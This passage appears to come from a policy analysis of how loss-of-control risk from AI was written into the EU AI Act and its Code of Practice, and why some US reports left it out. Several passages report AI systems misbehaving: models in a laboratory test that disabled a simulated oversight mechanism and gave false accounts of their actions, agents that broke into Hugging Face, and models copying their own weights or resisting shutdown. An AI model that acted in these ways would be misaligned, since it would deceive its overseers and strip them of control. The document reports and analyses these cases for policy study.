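The group also fought over "red lines," uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing them. By Metzinger's account, industry members then pushed to have the phrase deleted everywhere, along with the word "non-negotiable." Ursula Pachl of the consumer organization BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the phrase was removed. Digitaleurope would not comment. The December draft already used the heading "critical concerns" instead.

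Smuha pointed out that the final Guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the experts wrote, the system "should not proceed in that form." This is a real limit, but developers decide when they have reached it. Smuha also thought critics were wrong to blame the experts for writing non-binding rules, since the Commission had asked for them. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules on its critical concerns.

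Some commenters had wanted a softer text. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, feared that the draft's negative tone would put students off careers in AI and encourage "alarmists to delay progress." Molavi (2019), by contrast, argued that Europe needed effective red lines and law enforcement. A year later, Metzinger and a colleague from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts in its white paper on AI.

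They were too pessimistic about the red lines. The four examples that Klöver and Fanta listed fared quite well in the law that followed.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the 2024 AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens on their general behavior | Banned if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapped child |
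| AI that hides what it is | Chatbots must tell users that they are machines |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the law, which doesn't apply to military uses |

Loss of control was not among those four, and its route into the AI Act was different.

### A law about uses

The European Parliament (2020) cited both the robotics resolution and the Guidelines in a report that asked the Commission for binding rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It modeled the bill on EU product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a toy or an elevator is safe before selling it. The bill's rules depended on what people used the AI for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits, it required testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Most other uses had few rules or none.

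Regulating AI by its use is poorly suited to loss of control, because a model might copy itself to an outside server while doing an unregulated task, such as writing a poem. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

The Commission's proposal did include one rule about control, which required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The developers' checklist in the 2019 Guidelines had included a question about a stop button, so the idea passed from voluntary ethics into binding law almost unchanged. But the rule relied on the button working. The proposal did not deal with the possibility that systems might learn to avoid their off switch, although the Commons science committee had described research on this in 2016.

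The Parliament's special committee on AI, which worked alongside the negotiations, was mainly concerned with Europe's place in the world. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the Parliament adopted the committee's report by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Members warned that the EU had fallen behind in the global race for technological leadership, and wanted public debate to focus on AI's potential to complement human work.

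### General-purpose models arrive late

In late 2021 the Council, which represents the member governments, considered leaving general-purpose AI mostly outside the law. In December 2022 it proposed instead to apply some of the high-risk duties to these systems and settle the details later.

The Parliament went further in June 2023, when it voted 499 to 28 for its negotiating position. The position would have required developers of "foundation models," the large models on which other companies build products, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list did not include loss of control.

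That November, with the talks nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate only its uses, as the Commission had first proposed. They wanted developers to publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They also worried about competitiveness. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American laboratories. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

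The three governments had a lot of power to delay the law. Their countries hold about 47 percent of the EU's population, well above the 35 percent needed to block a law in the Council. But a blocking group must also include at least four states, so they needed one more.

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and respect copyright law, but only developers of the most capable models would have to assess and reduce "systemic risks." The three governments got part of what they had asked for, because companies could still use codes to show that they complied, but companies that broke the rules could be fined. President Macron still objected, warning days later that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

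In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 EU member states approved the text of the AI Act. The European Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model is widely used or through its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. For example, a flaw in one model could affect 10,000 businesses that use it for customer service. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Act sets no casualty threshold.

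Officials need a quick way to tell which models might pose such risks, so the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order and in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. At full capacity, the computing cluster described in Biden's order would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours.

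A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it knows that the model will. It can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. This power matters because computation is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computation.

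The language about control is in recital 110, which is not binding, rather than in the definition. The recital lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves." The first phrase appears almost word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed five weeks before the December deal.

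Loss of control therefore entered the AI Act much as it later entered the FRONTIER Act, in wording that other governments had already accepted. Negotiators might have argued for weeks over a new sentence on runaway AI, but they could copy one that China, the United States and several of their own governments had signed. Reluctant governments could also accept a recital more easily than an article, because a recital commits them to less.

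The binding duties are in article 55. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to do the following:

- test it, including with attacks meant to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware from intruders

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because the recital describes the danger and the article requires action on systemic risks, loss of control reaches the top of the five-step scale. The connection is indirect, and a company could have argued that its own model posed no such risk, but the Code of Practice made that argument much harder.

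### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Independent experts wrote it over almost a year, with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures for reducing risk, which gave him a role in drafting that he had not had as one of seventeen speakers at the US Senate's forum on AI risk.

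The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk, and it names four risks that a signatory must always examine: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." Its list of possible sources includes deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

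Loss of control stayed on the list of mandatory risks as the drafters shortened it. The first drafts, from late 2024, also named large-scale discrimination. In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies could consider, despite objections from civil society groups. American documents, by contrast, had usually kept bias and left out loss of control. The EU drafters may have made their choice partly because the EU already had laws on discrimination and high-risk rules on hiring and lending, while nothing else in European law covered a model that its developer could not shut down.

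Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that is unusually good at running computers by itself. For loss of control, it would have to go through these steps:

1. Write a safety framework that sets levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. One level might be the ability to rent a server and copy its own weights there without help.
2. Work out how the harm could come about, and test the model for the abilities and tendencies involved. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.
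3. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the framework, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. If it isn't, add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back.
5. Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision before the model goes on the market.
6. Keep watching the model after release, and report serious incidents.

Deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and ten days for a death. The drafters counted it as a security breach if a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours to report the same event.

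The third step is the weak one, because each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could get identical test results, and one could release its model while the other waited. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but the Code doesn't set a common limit on risk. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face much the same problem.

Another gap is that the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Code asks signatories to consider a model's whole life, including development, but it has little legal backing for models that stay inside the company. It is doubtful whether a European regulator could have fined a company under the AI Act for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. The British business committee found much the same gap in British rules in November 2026.

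### Who signed

More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which France and Germany had wanted to protect, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, even though that chapter imposes the heaviest duties. The company evidently objected more to the rules on copyright and transparency than to tests for loss of control.

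Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act." China's leading developers did not sign either. A company that does not sign must still obey the law, but has to find another way to persuade the Commission that it does.

The signatures are relevant to the British government's fear that it would lose access to frontier models if it regulated them. Most large American developers accepted the European duties and kept selling in Europe. The fear has some basis, since Meta had withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. But a developer would give up far more by leaving Europe, with its roughly 450 million people, than by leaving Britain.

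### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published a report on the European economy for the Commission. Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and former head of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in productivity, largely because it had missed out on digital technology. He criticized the burden that overlapping rules, including the AI Act, placed on technology companies.

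The same priority dominated the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. France, the host, announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to mobilize €200 billion across the EU. About sixty governments and organizations, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The signers praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention loss of control. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the threat to the integrity of information.

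The Paris statement left out catastrophic harm because the hosts had chosen a different subject. The omission can't be explained by difficulty in agreeing, since many of the same governments had warned of such harm at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. Britain and the United States declined to sign for nearly opposite reasons. British officials wanted more on global governance and national security, while Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and "hand-wringing about safety."

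That same week the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law to help people sue over harm from AI. In November 2025 it proposed delays to the AI Act, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
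|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
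| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | December 2, 2026 |

The push for competitiveness therefore delayed the AI Act's protections against everyday harms, but gave developers no extra time to meet its duties on loss of control, which cover models that might resist shutdown. A European woman whom a biased program screens out of a job, for example, has to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection, though older discrimination law still applies.

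This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a race for leadership pushes out catastrophic risk in particular. The cost of each rule probably mattered more. Thousands of European businesses would have had to comply with the high-risk duties, and the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The duties on systemic risk fall on perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American, and most had already signed the Code. In a speech in September 2025, Draghi said the Code had helped clarify developers' responsibilities, but he wanted a pause in the high-risk rules. In 2023, France and Germany had opposed the rules on powerful models because they hoped to build such models themselves.

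A law meant to reduce regulation added one new prohibition, which covers apps that make fake nude images of real people and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The US Congress had agreed almost unanimously on the same subject a year earlier.

### The Paris Call

France took up AI safety again after the break-ins of summer 2026. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

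OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. In Europe, the Call adds little to what those three companies had already accepted. Under the Code of Practice, they and Google must give the AI Office outside evaluations and incident reports, with deadlines counted in days.

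## Are risks left out because of politics, weak evidence or lobbying?

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, refers to loss of control, but the House task force's report four months later leaves the subject out. Legislators in the EU and the US could read the same research, so weak evidence can't be the whole reason for the difference, though it may still explain much of what American legislators omitted. Two other explanations could also account for the omissions without the three political filters: companies may have lobbied against anything that could lead to costly rules, or legislators may have had too little time for difficult subjects of any kind.

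Each explanation, if it were the only one at work, would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Timing | Place | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Treatment grows after tests and incidents | Similar everywhere | Scientific reviews are as quiet as political texts |
| Lobbying | Texts weaken as lobbying grows | Weakest where the companies are based | Duties disappear, while mentions and research grants stay |
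| Limited attention | Treatment follows the news | Depends on local events | Broad reports are thin on every hard subject |
| Competitiveness framing | Texts weaken as talk of a race grows | Weakest in countries trying to lead | Strategies about leadership say least |
| Committee structure | Little change until committees change | Differs between legislatures | Executive orders are unaffected |
| Need for agreement | Changes with the people who hold a veto | Differs with the rules for approval | Joint texts say less than one party's texts |

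### The case for sticking to demonstrated harms

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, praised the House report because it "prioritizes addressing demonstrable harms over speculative risks" and rejects "AI doom" scenarios. On this view, the members had no solid evidence about loss of control and were right to leave it out.

Some people who wanted much more regulation shared part of this view. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) approved of the members' attention to "real – not speculative – harms" from deepfakes and open models. Another argument for this view is practical, because legislators who write a rule for a danger that nobody has observed may choose the wrong remedy, which companies then have to follow for years.

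But if the evidence was too thin for legislators to discuss, it should also have been too thin for scientists.

### What scientists wrote at the same time

The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that the Bletchley summit commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chairs, can be compared fairly directly with the political texts because its editions came out around the same time as several of them.

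| Edition | What the writers said about loss of control | Political texts of about the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | The likelihood of extreme failures is "highly contentious" | Senate Roadmap: absent |
| First, January 2025 | Some experts think it implausible and others think it likely | House report and Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan: absent |
| Second, February 2026 | Current systems can't cause it, but show early signs of some of the abilities needed | Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the June 2026 House draft: proposed duties |

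Two international reports discussed loss of control without alarmism. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that even an irreversible loss of control of some systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. It also warned that expert opinion could not replace research, of which there was little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical, but added that managing them could require a lot of preparation.

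Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave the subject about eight pages in the second edition. They weighed the evidence for each of three conditions: a system must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and work somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In one laboratory test, for example, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and gave false accounts of what they had done. But models still couldn't reliably copy themselves to outside computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that policymakers had to prepare for a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous."

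Weak evidence therefore didn't prevent the writers from describing loss of control, as long as they said how weak it was. The House members could also have described the risk and the limits of the evidence in a paragraph.

They did have a harder job in one respect, because the second edition did not need its reviewers' approval. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to review it, but the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. An adviser could object to the section on loss of control, for example, but could not remove it. The second edition also made no policy recommendations, so the writers never had to agree on what anyone should do.

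The January 2025 edition describes a "broad consensus" that general-purpose AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats that sentence. This is the best defense of the House members, since a legislator who knew of this consensus could sensibly postpone a legal duty. It is a weaker reason for leaving the subject off a list of 15 areas for future exploration, because such a list is meant for subjects that can wait.

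The members also seem to have applied different standards of evidence to different risks. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect of AI on overall employment, and report that economists disagree about what will happen. Evidence of mass job losses was no stronger in 2024. Yet the House report has a chapter on education and the workforce, and Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, credited the members with describing worker dislocation.

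Scientific reports leave out risks too. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first had covered, partly because a United Nations panel was studying AI's broader effects. This division of work doesn't imply that the writers thought bias was harmless. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed. The evidence had grown between editions, so something other than weak evidence must explain that decision.

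The strength of the evidence better explains when policymakers took up a risk. Members of Congress wrote more about loss of control as researchers published more experiments on it. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists three texts that covered the risk before the break-in at Hugging Face, namely California's law, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the EU's Code of Practice. It also traces California's wording to an expert report on frontier AI policy. Those drafters acted on research and argument, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

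### Do scientific panels understate danger?

If scientists tend to be too cautious, the House report could understate the real danger by more than this comparison suggests. The best-known argument that they are comes from climate research. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists err "on the side of least drama," meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

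Their main evidence was a comparison of past projections with later measurements. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, projected that sea level would rise less than 2 millimeters a year. It rose 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006. The researchers also pointed to permafrost, frozen ground that holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Thawing could release some of that carbon and speed up warming, but no IPCC projection had included this effect.

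They suggested that scientists value restraint and fear that skeptics will accuse them of exaggerating. Neither cause requires a government to interfere.

The evidence is limited to a handful of measures, and the IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and the rate of sea level rise. Temperature projections in the next three reports were about right. Later sea level projections may have been too low simply because researchers didn't understand how ice sheets melt, and Brysse and colleagues accept that several causes probably contributed. One critic objected that the paper gives readers a way to bypass the evidence. A reader who assumes that every assessment understates the danger can treat any finding as worse than reported, and no finding could prove that reader wrong.

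The closest parallel to the omission of loss of control is the IPCC's treatment of permafrost. Its projections left out the potentially large effect of thawing permafrost, much as British officials leave an AI model's escape out of the National Risk Register because they can't estimate how likely it is.

The AI report may also contain one case of excessive caution. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't directly contradict them, because they reserve "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. One event also can't establish a bias, and AI researchers have no measurements comparable to tide-gauge records for checking their forecasts.

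### How much the industry spends

The number of people who reported lobbying the federal government on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles stayed near 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then almost tripled by 2025. These figures come from *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen.

| Year | AI lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Loss of control in a major federal text that year |
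|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | NSCAI called for research on aligning AI with human values |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | President Biden's order required companies to report certain tests |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | Absent from the Senate Roadmap and the House report |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill proposed compulsory testing |

In these figures, a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on Medicare counts as much as one who worked on frontier models full time. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hiring, but most of those companies and groups were outside the technology sector.

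Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. Preemption of state AI rules was a dominant subject that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

Lobbying spending kept rising in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July through September, 61 percent more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same months, though that figure covers all its lobbying, not just lobbying on AI (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

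Much more money went into elections. Before the 2026 midterms, AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

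Some of this money supported regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state laws. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

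### Did lobbying change the wording?

Lobbying alone does not explain when policy documents address catastrophic risk. President Trump's 2019 order omitted loss of control before the lobbying boom began in 2023, and House members proposed duties on it in 2026, after three years of rapid growth in lobbying. California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, passed a frontier AI law before Congress did.

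However, the timing doesn't rule out lobbying as a cause. Companies hire more lobbyists when legislators start writing serious bills, so strong bills and heavy lobbying can appear together even if the lobbying weakens the bills. Lobbying may also affect a bill after its introduction, when a chair decides whether to hold a vote.

The type of omission is more informative, because companies have more reason to oppose duties than mentions of a risk. Lobbying is therefore a more plausible explanation for the Roadmap's lack of duties than for its failure to mention loss of control. It is also consistent with how officials shortened the period of government access in the White House's 2026 order on frontier models after technology executives reportedly complained.

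Research on how outside groups affect official wording is scarce. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence on six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It looks for shared ideas about AI, especially ones that match the industry's account of the public interest. This method can identify ideas that legislators and companies share, but it can't show that a company's argument removed a passage from a report.

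*DOCKET* (2026) traces wording more directly, though it covers federal regulations on all subjects. Agencies publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then publish a final rule, so researchers can compare the three. The researchers used a language model to classify 1,000 comments, each paired with a provision that the agency had changed or added.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The final rule adopted specific phrasing from the comment | 13.8% |
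| The agency addressed the concern in its own words | 15.8% |
| Same topic, but no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

The first figure would probably be lower for a typical comment, because the sample included only provisions that had changed. The figures also don't separate companies from other commenters. Still, researchers could test the lobbying explanation the same way if the House task force released its drafts and the submissions it received.

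### Who else felt left out

Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* includes the complaint that the Roadmap never mentioned extinction, along with many others. Rumman Chowdhury, for example, said it neglected AI in criminal justice and apps that track women's health. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, found that civil society groups were almost uniformly critical. The table lists some of the reactions they collected beside reactions to the House report taken from Iyer and Hendrix.

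| Concern | Reaction to the Senate Roadmap | Reaction to the House report |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word, two of them in the appendix | The ACLU welcomed the attention to discrimination but wanted more concrete action |
| Workers | Evan Greer of Fight for the Future found almost nothing meaningful on their rights | AI Now found a description of job displacement but few meaningful recommendations |
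| Competition | Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute found no mention of market concentration | Radsch found it only among the areas for future exploration |
| Copyright and news | Public Knowledge found nothing on fair use | Radsch called the chapter "a giant letdown" that never mentions the news industry |
| Children's safety | The collection has no reaction from a children's group | Common Sense Media wanted companies to build in safety from the start |

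Advocates have a reason to call any report inadequate on their own subject, so these complaints are weak evidence of how much the reports said. They do show that people worried about catastrophe were not the only ones disappointed. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI policy in the Biden White House, described the Roadmap as "whittled down by compromise." Overton suspected that senators had softened the language on bias to make the document bipartisan. Both were describing how the need for agreement affected the treatment of bias, a harm with far better evidence than loss of control had.

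Readers disagreed about whether the Roadmap said too little or too much about catastrophe. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, welcomed the Roadmap's recognition of risks from AGI but wanted regulation. Matt Mittelsteadt of the free-market Mercatus Center objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks," such as one on classifying AI like nuclear secrets.

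The senators gave catastrophic risk at least as much attention in the Roadmap as some other issues that would be costly to address. They named it and asked for money to deal with AI-enhanced weapons, but they did not mention market concentration or loss of control. Rules on either would have fallen on the largest developers.

Loss of control did worse in the House report, with neither a chapter nor a place among the areas for future exploration. Bias, workers and copyright had chapters, though the copyright chapter was disappointing, and competition was listed for future exploration. Limited attention can explain short or vague treatment, but it is a poor explanation for leaving a subject off a list when adding it would have taken one more line.

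### Why the cases can't settle it

Politics explains some of these differences better than weak evidence or lobbying does. In 2024, neither AI-assisted biological weapons nor loss of control had known victims. Of the two, the Roadmap recommended action only on the weapons, which, unlike loss of control, fell within the remit of existing committees and could be linked to foreign threats. In 2025, two like-minded senators were able to propose duties on loss of control, before the break-in and during record lobbying, because they needed nobody else's consent.

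The filters don't explain other cases well. Catastrophic risk returned to policy documents in 2026, although committees and talk of beating China had changed little. New incidents, expert research and state laws explain its return better. President Trump's orders also omitted loss of control, even though no Democrat could veto them.

There are too few documents to separate the explanations. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, but Congress produced only two main bipartisan AI reports in 2024. The documents also aren't independent. The FRONTIER Act borrows from California, and the AI Act borrows from Bletchley. Model capabilities, incidents, public concern and lobbying spending all rose between 2023 and 2026, so any change in the documents over that period coincided with all four.

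The explanations may also apply at different stages of drafting. Evidence affects what staff put in the first draft, lobbying affects which remedies they are willing to suggest, and a colleague's veto affects what stays in the final report. The task force's working papers would be more revealing than another finished report because they could show whether anyone proposed a chapter on frontier models and who objected.
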